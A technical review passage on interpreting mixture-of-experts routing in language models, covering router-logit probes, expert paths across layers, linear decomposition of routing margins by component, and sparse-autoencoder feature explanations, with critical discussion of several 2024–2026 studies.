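One router layer retains most of the information that a linear probe can find in the residual stream, despite having one-sixteenth as many entries, and nine router layers recover the rest. This doesn't show that the routers' directions are specially suited to reasoning behaviour, because 128 random directions in the residual stream might support an equally good probe. That would mean the information is spread widely enough for almost any projection to capture it.

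Wording explains part of the result. When Wang and colleagues predicted the label of a whole segment, router logits scored 0.709, token embeddings 0.624 and word counts 0.566. The extra information in the logits must come from context, but the words alone were enough for most of the score. Removing the first five tokens of each segment lowered the probe's score from 0.693 to 0.677 on the same segments, so opening phrases such as "Wait" were not essential. Later words could still reveal a segment's role.

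The selected experts also carry this information, so the probes do not depend entirely on the logits of unselected experts. A probe that used only how often each expert was selected in four layers scored 0.701 on new solutions from the same dataset and 0.561 on other subjects, such as code and general knowledge. The drop suggests that some of the signal was specific to a subject or its wording.

Wang and colleagues also ranked experts by how much more often the router selected them during a behaviour than in the dataset overall. In the layer with the clearest patterns, the top ten experts for a behaviour had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.511 between datasets, or nearly seven shared experts. With randomly reassigned labels, the similarity was 0.202. How often the router selected these experts predicted reflection well in other datasets, with an AUC of 0.863 (the chance that a segment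 with the behaviour ranks above one without it). Execution was much harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.631, perhaps because calculations vary more between subjects.

Editing the scores of such experts shortened the output of four models by a median of 30% and barely affected accuracy. Equally large edits to random experts lengthened the output in 14 of 16 cases. The selected experts therefore affect how the models reason, but the edits do not show that routers normally choose them because of the behaviour, since editing the scores of an expert that processes words common in planning could have the same effect.

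*Beyond the Trace* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used routing to reconstruct a more detailed description of the model's state. The study defined 64 scores that measure how strongly a hidden state points towards groups of related words, such as words for caution or arithmetic, even if the model never writes those words. It predicted these scores from the experts' accumulated weights in three layers. The median correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.69–0.86 over complete solutions to competition mathematics problems, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. It was 0.42–0.48 when the scores were predicted from a single token's routing.

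Chen and colleagues checked whether routing merely reflected the text by removing the part of each score that word counts and solution length could predict. In gpt-oss-20b, routing explained about 8% of the remaining variation, compared with 1–2% when they swapped the routing records of different solutions to the same problem. Routing therefore contains information about a particular solution beyond its word counts and length. But the correlations before this removal correspond to roughly half or more of the variation, so most of what routing recovered could also be predicted from word counts and length.

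## What sequences of experts across layers encode

A probe given the routing from nine layers identified reasoning steps better than a probe given the routing from any single layer, which makes sense if different layers sort tokens in different ways. For example, an expert in one layer might process punctuation, numbers and surnames, and an expert in the next layer might process punctuation, verbs and place names. A token routed to both is probably punctuation, but routing to either one alone would not be enough to tell.

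The sequence of experts that a token visits across layers is its expert path. Most studies keep only the top-1 expert in each layer, so a path is a list with one expert number per layer. With four experts per layer, three layers allow 4³ = 64 paths. The extra layers help only if they divide the tokens differently. If all the tokens from expert 1 go to expert 3 in the next layer, all those from expert 2 go to expert 4, and so on, the second choice adds nothing. In terms of entropy, where $E_l$ is the choice in layer $l$,

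$$H(E_1, \ldots, E_L) = H(E_1) + H(E_2 \mid E_1) + \ldots + H(E_L \mid E_1, \ldots, E_{L-1}).$$

Each layer's choice of experts adds only the information that can't be predicted from the choices in earlier layers. Nuriyev and Kulp found that in gpt-oss-20b, the choices around layer 11 had relatively little mutual information with those in early or late layers, so combining layers from different depths should be especially informative in that model.

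### How many paths tokens take

Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, counted the paths that tokens took through a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer, which allows about 10²⁹ paths. The 7.18 million tokens in a test set took 6,263,708 different paths. They conclude that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the possible paths, but any test set of this size would use only a small fraction, because 7.18 million tokens can take at most 7.18 million paths.

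Some tokens shared a path, which would almost never happen with random routing, so there is some real clustering. But the counts imply that at least 5.3 million tokens, or 74%, had a path that no other token in the test set took. The estimated path entropy of 22.2 bits is close to 22.8 bits, the maximum for a sample of this size, so the true entropy could be much higher.

Gu and colleagues found that some of the paths shared by many tokens mostly processed punctuation, names, expressions of time, or verbs of speech such as "said" and "explained". Differences between rarer paths may matter little to performance. In a variant of the model whose neighbouring layers share a router, they allowed only the 500 most frequent paths after the first 1.25% of training. Average accuracy on standard tests was 48.9%, compared with 48.7% for unrestricted routing. With only ten paths, it fell to 46.2%. The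 model could adapt to the restriction during training, so this doesn't show that a model trained without the restriction could lose its rare paths without harm.

### How much the visible part changes between layers

Ye and colleagues argue that paths are informative because routers in successive layers respond to different information. They trained probes on the router-visible and router-blind parts of the residual stream to predict the top-1 expert in the same layer and the next. The approximate accuracies across six models were as follows.

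| Input to the probe | Expert in the same layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | 99% | 35% |
| Blind part | 67% | 65–75% |

The paper's conclusion that the visible part contains "almost no information" about the next layer's choice is too strong. Chance is about 3% with 32 experts and below 1% with 128, so 35% is far above chance, even allowing for some experts being chosen more often than others. The blind part also has far more dimensions, so it would probably predict the next choice better even if the router's directions were picked at random.

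Ye and colleagues also describe a hand-off, in which experts transform the blind part to prepare the next layer's visible part. The probes are weak evidence for this, because the blind part predicts the choice of expert in the next layer about as well as in the current layer, where it cannot influence the choice.

The second measurement compares each part with its counterpart in the next layer. The cosine similarity of the blind parts settled at 0.75–0.90, while the visible parts were much less similar. But neighbouring routers have different weights, so their visible parts would differ even if the residual stream did not change. For example, if one router responds only to the first coordinate and the next only to the second, the vector (1, 1) has visible parts (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine similarity is zero.

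If two routers respond to unrelated subspaces that each cover a share $q$ of the dimensions, the visible parts of an unchanged vector at the two routers have a cosine of about $q$, and the blind parts have a cosine of about $1 - q$. For OLMoE, these values are 0.03 and 0.97. A large gap between the two cosines is therefore expected from the dimensions of the subspaces alone, and it does not show that the information used for routing is short-lived.

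Labzin and colleagues measured more directly how much carries over between layers. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they removed the direction that shifts all logits equally, then fitted a linear map from one layer's visible part to the next layer's. These maps explained 49–79% of the variation in the next layer's visible part, depending on the model. A single map shared by all layers explained only 3–22%, mostly because the coordinates of each layer's visible part are arbitrary and can be rotated without changing the logits if the router's weights rotate too. When they rotated the layers so that each token's coordinates matched as closely as possible across layers, a shared map explained 39–71%.

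The part of the residual stream visible to the router does change faster than some other parts. Labzin and colleagues could predict 79–86% of the variation in the next layer's principal components, compared with 37–54% for the router's directions. This comparison is fairer because both sets have the same number of dimensions, and it supports a weaker version of the claim by Ye and colleagues.

The information that carries over from one layer to the next is also useful for routing. In OLMoE, visible parts predicted from the previous layer recovered about 70% of the selected experts on one data split, compared with 12.5% by chance. In layers 9 to 13 of a Granite model, replacing the real visible parts with predicted ones raised the prediction loss by only 0.007. Errors accumulated over longer stretches, and replacing the visible parts in ten consecutive layers of Phi-tiny-MoE raised the loss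 by 0.30.

### Three uses of the colon

In the best-known illustration of expert paths, Ye and colleagues plotted the paths of 500 occurrences of the token ":" through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paths differed visibly between three uses of the colon: introducing a type annotation in code (as in "a: int"), introducing a list or explanation, and separating hours from minutes.

The token is the same in all three cases, so the difference must come from context. But the routers might be responding to the previous token or the type of text instead of the colon's function. The colon in a time follows a number, while the colon in a type annotation usually follows a variable name and appears in code. Comparing "09:30" with a football score or a ratio would keep these cues more similar. The texts also came from language models prompted to produce each use, which may have made the three groups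 more uniform than in ordinary writing.

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, repeated the example in the same model. They defined the typical path for each use as the most common top-1 expert in each layer. The typical paths for the three uses had different experts in 26 of the 32 layers from 8 to 39. They then forced colons in type annotations onto the path for times by adding a constant to the logit of one expert per layer. This raised the share of digits in the generated text from 9% to 79%, whereas forcing a random path gave 2%.

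The experts on a path can therefore help produce the kind of text that normally follows, but this doesn't show which property of the context made the router choose them. The forcing was also unnaturally strong, giving the chosen expert about 96% of the routing weight, whereas a top-1 expert normally gets about 42%.

### Tokens that share a path

Ye and colleagues also looked for paths that group different words by meaning. They ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens that had the same top-1 expert in every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with a similar meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat, and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald.

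They conclude that individual experts are polysemantic, meaning that they process unrelated kinds of tokens, while paths are monosemantic, with one meaning each. They describe the examples as representative of thousands of groups but do not report what share of tokens belongs to such groups. The share could be small, judging by Gu and colleagues' count, although that count comes from a different model and longer paths.

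The comparison described earlier grouped tokens by clusters of similar vectors instead of by actual experts. Ten tokens from a group included an average of 4.3 different vocabulary entries for the visible part, 1.1 for the blind part, and 1.4 for the whole residual stream. Some of the visible part's entries may be variants of one word, since "Wait" and "wait" count as separate entries.

These averages come from 100 groups per part, after an automated rater removed those it found uninterpretable. At least 95% of the groups passed for every part, including blind-part groups that consisted almost entirely of one repeated token. Passing therefore shows that a group's tokens have something in common, which may be only their spelling. Ye and colleagues describe the visible-part clusters as "substantially more monosemantic" in their abstract, but the rating showed no such difference, although the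 groups did differ in the variety of their words.

Ye and colleagues also do not report rating groups of tokens that share only one expert, a comparison their main claim needs. If paths are monosemantic and experts are not, those groups should fail the same test much more often. *The Expert Strikes Back* takes the opposite view, that individual experts can already be interpreted. For example, it labels one expert in layer 7 of OLMoE as an expert for colons and newlines that separate list items. In a balanced OLMoE layer, each expert processes an eighth of all tokens, so a label this narrow probably describes only part of what that expert does.

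Coherent groups also don't show that routers sort tokens by meaning. Nine choices among 32 clusters allow about 35 trillion combinations, so tokens that match on all nine must have very similar vectors in all nine layers. They would probably look related whichever directions the clusters were based on. Groups based on the blind part, which the router does not respond to, were coherent too. The comparison with random slices suggested earlier would also show whether the variety of words is specific to the router's directions.

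There is better evidence that paths can reflect meaning across languages. Athmaram and colleagues built a path from the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B used most often for Chinese words about religion, then forced the model to use this path on neutral English prompts. The total probability of English religious words as the next token was about 0.8%, seven times as high as with a random path. The Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the effect cannot come from repeating the words used to build the path. However, forcing the path hardly changed the text the model wrote, and only religion and money had strong effects among the nine concepts tested.

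Even when a concept has a typical path, not all of its tokens follow it. On average, 47% of tokens in religious contexts had the same top-1 expert in a layer, compared with 19% of generic tokens. If layers were independent, only about 0.1% of the religious tokens would follow the most common choice through nine layers in a row. They are not, so the true share is higher, but requiring an exact match probably splits most concepts into many small groups.

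### Predicting experts from earlier choices

The expert a token uses in one layer helps predict which expert it will use in the next. In *Exploiting Inter-Layer Expert Affinity for Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts Model Inference*, Yao, Anthony and colleagues (2024) measured how likely tokens were to use each expert, given the expert they used in the previous layer. In a model with 32 experts per layer, tokens from any one expert went mostly to a few experts in the next layer. Placing those experts on the same GPU reduced communication between GPUs. *Read-ME* (2024) gives an example from Mixtral, where over 70% of the tokens that used experts 3 and 5 in the 30th layer used experts 1 and 5 in the 31st.

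Popular experts can inflate such probabilities, but Gu and colleagues' model is easier to interpret because they trained it to spread tokens evenly across experts. They paired each expert with one in the next layer, and a token's top-1 expert in that next layer was the paired one 62% of the time. If all 16 experts were equally popular and successive choices were independent, this would happen about 6% of the time. The result contradicts the informal argument in their appendix, which treats the choices of separately trained routers as nearly independent.

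Knowing which experts a token used in earlier layers helps predict its routing better than knowing only those in the previous layer. Li, Tahara and Sei (2026), in *Beyond the Previous Layer*, trained linear probes to predict a token's router logits in a later layer from the experts it had used in preceding layers. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the logits that the probe explains, averaged over experts. The columns show how many preceding layers the probe's input covered.

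| Model and predicted layer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 12 | 0.599 | 0.623 | 0.647 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
| JetMoE, layer 12 | 0.209 | 0.350 | 0.352 | 0.383 | – |
| JetMoE, layer 20 | 0.139 | 0.249 | 0.344 | 0.355 | – |

The OLMoE analysis was exploratory, but Li and colleagues preregistered the main JetMoE comparison, between four layers and one. The gains were 0.143 (95% confidence interval 0.110–0.179) and 0.205 (0.169–0.244). A small neural network given only the previous layer's selection did barely better than the linear probe, so the gains don't seem to come from the probe's simplicity. The samples were small, with 512 tokens for training and 256 for testing, all from Wikipedia and all at the same position.

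JetMoE may gain more because each of its selections carries less information. It activates two of eight experts, so one selection carries at most 4.8 bits, compared with at most 32 bits in OLMoE.

In OLMoE, a probe that received only the first layer's selection still predicted layer 12's router logits with an $R^2$ of 0.14, probably because both layers respond to lasting properties of the token, such as its identity. If earlier selections explain two-thirds of the variation in layer 12's logits, much of that layer's choice repeats information already in those selections rather than sorting tokens in a new way.

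### Prediction without direct influence

Yao and colleagues' probabilities do not show that earlier routing decisions "will largely affect" later ones, as they write. If one layer's router sends all digits to expert 5 and the next layer's router sends all digits to expert 9, the first choice predicts the second perfectly. But if someone forced a digit to expert 2 in the earlier layer, the later router might still choose expert 9, because the token's embedding would still be in the residual stream.

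The gain from older selections does not show that routers remember earlier choices either. Each selection is a rough summary of the residual stream, which changes gradually from layer to layer, so several selections describe it better than one, just as several imprecise readings of a slowly changing temperature are better than the latest alone. Li and colleagues make the same distinction and do not claim that their result shows causal memory. If their probes had received the previous layer's full residual stream, the older selections might have added little or nothing.

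Earlier choices can still influence later ones indirectly, since each selected expert adds its output to the residual stream. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced active experts in up to three layers of two models and measured the change in the scores of possible answers. Derivative-based estimates of this change, which miss the jumps when a later router switches experts, were often inaccurate. When they kept the later selections fixed, the error of these estimates fell by about 99%, so the replacements must have been changing which experts later layers selected. The average effect on the answer scores was still 91–93% as large, so most of it did not depend on those switches.

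All of this influence passes through the experts' outputs, so if two experts gave exactly the same output with the same weight, swapping them would leave every later router's input unchanged. *Layerwise Recurrent Router for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes a design that also passes a separate state from each router to the next, so an earlier router could influence a later one even if the experts' outputs stayed the same.

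## Which earlier parts of the model determine a routing decision

The token's embedding, attention blocks and earlier experts can influence a later router only through what they add to the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a sum and the router is linear, each logit splits exactly into one part per component. These parts show which components favoured an expert for a particular token, but not what the router would have chosen without a given component, because removing it would also change the outputs of later components.

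### One term per component

Counting layers from 0, the vector on its way to the router in layer $\ell$, before normalisation, is

$$h = e_t + \sum_{c=0}^{\ell} a_c + \sum_{c=0}^{\ell-1} f_c,$$

where $e_t$ is the token's embedding, $a_c$ the attention output in layer $c$ and $f_c$ the combined output of that layer's experts. Expert outputs enter the sum exactly as a dense block's output would, which *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) confirmed numerically in two Granite models.

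Let expert $j$ be the threshold expert, whose logit sets the cut-off for expert $i$. With the normalisation gains $G$ and scale $\rho$ defined earlier, the routing margin of expert $i$ is

$$m_i = \sum_u C_u, \qquad C_u = \frac{(r_i - r_j) \cdot G\,u}{\rho},$$

where $u$ runs over all the components in the first sum. The result is exact because the formula divides every component by the same $\rho$, the value the model actually computed for this token. A bias added directly to the logits contributes one more term.

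In the made-up example below, a router in layer 1 selects one of three experts. The last column gives the variance of each row's three scores.

| Component | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Term in A's margin over B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.9 | 0.18 |
| Attention, layer 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.01 |
| Experts, layer 0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.38 |
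| Attention, layer 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0.19 |
| Total logit | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 | +0.3 | 0.18 |

The router selects expert A, and only the embedding favours A over B. The layer-0 experts add more to A's logit than any other component does, but they add even more to B's, so they reduce A's margin over B.

### Measuring influence in four models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, applied this kind of accounting to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. They split logits instead of margins, first dividing each logit among the embedding, the attention blocks and the MoE blocks. They then divided each attention block's part among its heads (the units that attend in parallel) and the tokens each head attends to, and each MoE block's part among the selected experts. They used up to 5,000 web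 texts, cut to 32 tokens each. The main averages leave out the first token, where the pattern was completely different.

To measure a component's influence on a router, they took the variance of the scores it gives to that router's $N$ experts:

$$\text{Var}(s^{u}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(s^{u}_n - \bar{s}^{\,u}\right)^2$$

A component that shifts all the logits equally has zero variance, as it should. But a component with high variance didn't necessarily decide the outcome, because the variance covers all the experts, including those far below the cut-off. In the example, the layer-0 experts have twice the embedding's variance, mostly because they give expert C a low score.

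The variances also don't show when components offset each other. The four components' variances in the example add up to 0.76, but the variance of the total logits is only 0.18, because the layer-1 attention favours C and cancels much of the layer-0 experts' contribution. Measuring each component by the covariance between its scores and the total logits would avoid this problem, because these covariances add up exactly to the total variance.

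Li and colleagues also averaged each component's positive and negative scores separately, and described positive scores as promoting experts and negative scores as inhibiting them. This is misleading because a component that gives every expert a score of −1 would look strongly inhibitory without changing which experts are selected. Their finding that attention blocks promote experts mainly in nearby layers but inhibit them over longer distances may therefore partly reflect score shifts that are the same for all experts.

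### Which components dominate at which depth

In OLMoE, the embedding directly and strongly influenced the first two routers, but its influence fell rapidly after that. Attention influenced the router in layer 0 most. Each attention block usually had its largest effect on the router in its own layer, and its influence faded in later layers. From about layer 4 onwards, the outputs of earlier MoE blocks generally influenced routers more than attention outputs did. Li and colleagues report broadly similar results for the other three models, although attention and the embedding could matter more again in some of the top layers.

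The length of a component's output did not reliably predict its influence on routing. Late layers added long vectors to the residual stream but did not necessarily have a high variance, because much of a long vector can lie in the part of the residual stream that the router does not read, or can shift all the logits equally.

The split by head shows one way context reaches the router. Li and colleagues gave OLMoE prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the expected next word is "Mary". Some late heads attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt and help the model predict the name. The information these heads took from "Mary" also separated the last layer's experts more than the output of heads with no clear role in the task did. But the variances were well below 0.001, compared with several tenths for the most influential whole blocks, so each head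 had only a small effect by this route.

A few individual experts affected routers unusually far beyond their own layer. In OLMoE, expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 most strongly influenced routers around layer 6 and still affected much later ones. The influence of expert 30 in layer 2 grew until the last layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 92 in layer 2 had the most influence on all later routers, while expert 68 in layer 1 mainly affected the next router. The OLMoE results were similar on mathematical text, and the layer-level pattern hardly changed when the model selected 4, 16 or all 64 experts instead of 8.

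These influential experts overlap only partly with the "super experts" mentioned earlier, which produce extremely large activations. According to *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026), removing the few super experts is catastrophic for a model. Yet one super expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite ranked only 55th for its influence on the next layer's router. Its rank may be low partly because the main averages exclude first tokens, which often act as the attention sinks that super experts respond to.

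### Interventions on the influential experts

Li and colleagues checked their variance measure by subtracting the scores of one layer-1 expert at a time from the logits in layers 5, 10 and 15 of OLMoE and counting how many places the original top eight experts moved in the ranking. Subtracting expert 9's scores caused by far the largest shifts. Across layer-1 experts, the rank correlation between variance and movement was 0.58–0.71, so variance is a reasonable but rough guide to how much an expert affects later rankings.

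This check depends on the accounting, because it removes the calculated scores rather than rerunning the model without the expert. The measure also counts changes of order among the top eight, even though these don't change which experts are selected.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues set an expert's output to zero and recalculated the variances in later layers. Zeroing expert 9 in layer 1 removed the unusual influence of both layer 1 and layer 4, while zeroing a different layer-1 expert left both in place. They conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14 in layer 4.

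Zeroing expert 14 also greatly weakened the influence of layer 1, which is a stranger result. Layer 1 has already produced its output by the time layer 4 runs, and the later routers' weights are fixed, so layer 1's scores can shrink only if the normalisation scale $\rho$ grows. The residual stream must therefore have become longer when expert 14's output was missing. Li and colleagues mention normalisation as one possible cause, but it is the only cause for the direct scores.

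A likely reason is that expert 14 normally cancels a large part of the residual stream. If it cancels expert 9's output, the two experts' scores also largely cancel in later logits. Subtracting only expert 9's scores would then leave expert 14's scores with nothing to offset them, and the ranking would change far more than if expert 9 had never run. Measuring the correlation between the two experts' scores would show whether this happens.

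In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the eighth-ranked expert with the ninth, tenth or last. The average variances in later layers barely changed, so they infer that the gap at the cut-off has little effect on later routing. But averages over thousands of texts can stay the same even if many individual tokens go to different experts.

### What the embedding's term leaves out

Token identity still matters after the first few layers, even though the embedding's direct influence falls rapidly. The lookup tables described earlier predicted much of the routing in layer 11 of OLMoE from the token alone, and the embedding's direct term is small in that layer.

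Token identity also reaches late routers through the attention and expert blocks that process the embedding. The accounting assigns this information to those blocks, even if it came entirely from the current token. The direct term therefore measures only the part of token identity's effect that comes directly from the original embedding vector.

The direct term also depends on context only through the scale $\rho$. When Li and colleagues plotted the embedding's scores, function words such as determiners and conjunctions grouped by part of speech, while nouns, verbs and other content words were mixed. An embedding is the same in every sentence, so these groups reflect how words are typically used, not whether "drink" is a noun or a verb in a given text. First tokens also grouped together, either because their scale differs or because texts tend to begin with particular words.

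*DePass* (2025) instead divides each hidden state into one part per input token and carries the parts forward through the layers. Multiplying those parts by an expert's row of router weights would estimate how much of that expert's logit at "bank" comes from "bank" itself and how much from "river" earlier in the sentence. A simpler approach would average each component's scores over many occurrences of the same token. Differences between tokens' averages would show how much token information the component carries, although the contexts in which each token usually appears would also contribute to them.

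### Direct contribution and full effect

A component's direct contribution is its own term in the margin. Its full effect is the change in the margin when the model runs without it and all later components respond. If the threshold expert and the normalisation scale stay the same, removing component $u$ changes the margin by

$$\Delta m_i = -C_u + \sum_{v \text{ after } u} \Delta C_v.$$

The sum covers the changes in later components' terms. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) used a similar sum to measure how later layers compensate for a missing one when a model predicts the next token.

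In the example, the term for the layer-0 experts is −0.2, so removing them raises A's margin over B from 0.3 to 0.5. But the logits for A, B and C fall to 2.0, 1.5 and 2.2, so the router selects C. C replaces B as the threshold expert, and A's margin becomes −0.2. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their estimates for interpretable features. Recalculating all the logits avoids this error but still assumes that the layer-1 attention output stays the same. If that attention block relied on the removed experts, its contribution to C's logit might fall from 1.3 to 0.7. C's logit would then be 1.6, and the router would still select A.

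Removing a component also changes the normalisation scale, so estimates that hold the scale fixed can have large errors for output logits. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared such estimates for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small with the true direct effects and found an average error of 49% of the average effect. The error was zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without normalisation. The problem is less serious for expert selection because, without a bias, rescaling does not change the order of the logits. Rescaling does change the size of the margins between them, which affects any comparison of how strongly different components influence those margins.

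When a component is removed, later components often compensate for it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with outputs from unrelated text. For many late heads, the logit of the correct next token fell by less than the head's direct contribution. For example, removing a head that contributes 0.5 may lower the logit by only 0.2. One cause is that some later neurons normally cancel part of the head's output and stop doing so when it is gone. The amount of compensation varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original contribution. The experiments used dense models and output logits, but a router logit is also a linear function of the normalised residual stream, so the same thing can happen in routing. Li and colleagues zeroed outputs, which Rushing and Nanda advise against because it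 changes the length of the residual stream more than other replacements do.

The full effect of removing an expert also depends on what replaces it. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) isolates an expert's contribution without replacing it or adjusting the other experts' weights. Xu and colleagues substituted an inactive expert, recalculated the weights and let routers outside the edited layers choose freely. The two procedures can produce different results for the same expert.

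Measurements of prediction loss suggest that OLMoE can tolerate the removal of most of a layer's selected experts. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the seven experts with the highest routing weights out of the eight selected in a layer. The average loss rose by 0.02 to 0.08 nats for five of the six layers tested, but by 0.43 nats for the model's final layer. The final layer has no later layers to compensate for it, which fits the findings on self-repair, but its output also feeds directly into the prediction. The median increase for that layer was below 0.02 nats, so a minority of tokens accounted for most of the rise. These figures don't measure routing, and later routers may have changed their selections considerably even where the loss hardly changed.

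## Explaining routing decisions with interpretable features

Splitting a routing margin among the model's components shows how much each one contributed to the choice of expert, but a result like "the layer-7 experts contributed 0.4" reveals little about the text. To explain a decision in words, researchers need to split the residual stream into parts that correspond to recognisable properties, such as "name of an electronic component" or "closing bracket in code". Lasy and colleagues attempt this with RouterInterp, which uses sparse autoencoders to find such parts and a language model to describe them.

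### Features as parts of the residual stream

Individual entries of the residual stream are hard to interpret because a model represents far more properties than the vector has entries, so each entry takes part in representing many unrelated things. Researchers call this overlap superposition. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), like the one that Olson and colleagues trained on DeepSeek-R1, to separate the overlapping properties. An SAE writes the residual stream $h$ that enters a layer as

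$$h = b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f + \varepsilon,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_f$ the direction of feature $f$, $z_f$ the feature's activation and $\varepsilon$ the reconstruction error. An encoder computes the activations and sets all but the largest to zero, and training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the error small. The training data contain no labels, so researchers have to interpret the features afterwards.

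For OLMoE, Lasy and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 features, 32 of them active for each token. For gpt-oss-20b, they used public SAEs with 131,072 features and either 64 or 128 active. All the SAEs describe the residual stream before a layer's attention block, so Neuronpedia, an online library of interpretable features, lists one of the gpt-oss sets under the output of layer 15, the vector that enters layer 16.

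### Dividing one margin among features

Because the router is linear, the decomposition from the previous section also applies to features. With the normalisation scale fixed at its actual value, an expert's margin is exactly the sum of one term for each active feature, one for the constant $b$, one for the reconstruction error and one for the output of the layer's own attention block.

The example below uses invented numbers for the token "diode" in "Connect the diode to ground". The layer selects four of 32 experts, including expert A. Each row gives one part's contribution to A's margin over the threshold expert.

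| Part of the residual stream | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| Feature: names of electronic components | +0.9 |
| Feature: noun after "the" in technical text | +0.3 |
| Feature: instructions to the reader | −0.5 |
| The other 125 active features | −0.5 |
| Constant | +0.1 |
| Reconstruction error | −0.4 |
| This layer's attention output | +0.5 |
| Margin | +0.4 |

The electronics feature contributes most. Without it, if nothing else changed, the margin would be −0.5 and the router would drop expert A. The features and the constant add up to +0.3, so a researcher who looked only at the SAE's reconstruction would correctly predict that the router selects A. The prediction would be right partly by luck, because with the SAE's error included, everything in the residual stream before this layer's attention adds up to −0.1, and the attention output then makes the margin positive.

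Lasy and colleagues estimate each feature's contribution with a gradient, which gives the rate at which the margin changes as the vector moves:

$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f \cdot \nabla m_i$$

Removing feature $f$ changes the margin of expert $i$ by approximately $-c_{if}$. This approximation does not account for the reconstruction error or the possibility that another expert becomes the threshold.

These estimates need not add up to the margin. Without a bias, rescaling the router's unnormalised input leaves every logit unchanged, so the margin has zero slope along that input. If the gradient includes the normalisation step, the contributions from all parts of the input therefore add up to zero, whatever the margin. They add up to the margin only when the scale is held fixed, as in the table. The estimates can still rank features by how much they support an expert, which is enough for RouterInterp.

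### From features to a written explanation

A feature that supports an expert on every token says nothing about when the router selects that expert. Lasy and colleagues therefore compare a feature's average positive contribution on tokens that go to the expert with its average on tokens that don't:

$$S_{if} = \mathbb{E}[c_{if}^+ \mid i \text{ selected}] - \mathbb{E}[c_{if}^+ \mid i \text{ not selected}], \qquad c_{if}^+ = \max(c_{if}, 0)$$

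Suppose one feature contributes 0.5 on average when the router selects the expert and 0.4 when it doesn't, while another contributes 0.3 and 0.02. The second feature scores higher because its averages differ by 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the first. Because these are averages over all of an expert's tokens, a feature that adds 2 to the margin but is active on 1% of them scores at most 0.02. The method therefore favours common features over rare ones, even if the rare ones are decisive when they occur.

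Lasy and colleagues tried two simpler ways to choose features. One used the difference in a feature's average activation between selected and unselected tokens, and the other used the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the expert's router row. In all five gpt-oss layers, features chosen by contribution predicted the routing best, and cosine similarity did worst when the sets were small. This is unsurprising because cosine similarity ignores how often and how strongly a feature is active, and because a router row also contains the common direction, which cannot affect the selection.

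RouterInterp keeps the 45 highest-scoring features for each expert and assigns each feature to at most one expert. For each feature, it collects passages where the feature is active, both ones where the router selects the expert and ones where it does not. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads both groups and writes a description of when the router selects the expert, merging features that show the same pattern.

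Using 45 features is a compromise between the length of the descriptions and their score. Going from 25 to 45 added about 90 tokens and improved the score by only about 0.03. The explanations for a gpt-oss layer use at most 1,440 of its 131,072 features, or 1%, compared with 9% in OLMoE. They also leave gaps because each feature is assigned to only one expert. Each token goes to several experts, so a feature may support four of them about equally but appear in only one explanation.

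Lasy and colleagues give the explanation for one randomly picked expert, expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. It lists words for injuries such as "bruised" and "blister", code and mathematical notation, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors.

### Predicting the router's choice from features

Before describing the features in words, Lasy and colleagues checked how well they predict routing. For each expert, they trained a logistic regression on all of a token's active features to predict whether the router selects that expert. They then trained the same kind of classifier on an equal number of the residual stream's largest entries, and another on an equal number of its largest principal components. In layer 11 of OLMoE, the macro-F1 was 0.740 for SAE features, 0.666 for entries and 0.680 for principal components. All three did better than the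 token-based lookup tables.

The table gives the results for gpt-oss-20b with 128 active features. The second column is the share of the residual stream's variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and the last is the score of the written explanations in a separate test, described below.

| Layer | Not reconstructed | SAE features | Largest entries | Principal components | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
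| 4 | 3.7% | 0.569 | 0.519 | 0.544 | 0.531 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.702 | 0.638 | 0.623 | 0.509 |
| 12 | 13.7% | 0.730 | 0.586 | 0.536 | 0.456 |
| 16 | 19.1% | 0.439 | 0.559 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| 20 | 11.7% | 0.789 | 0.630 | 0.366 | 0.448 |

SAE features predict routing best in every layer except layer 16. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the advantage is specific to the learned features and that not every linear reading of the residual stream would predict routing as well. However, the comparison is not quite even, because the identities of the 128 active features out of 131,072 can carry about 1,460 bits, while those of the 128 largest residual stream entries out of 2,880 can carry only about 750. A linear classifier on the full residual stream would be a useful further comparison and would show how much of the routing is linearly predictable from it.

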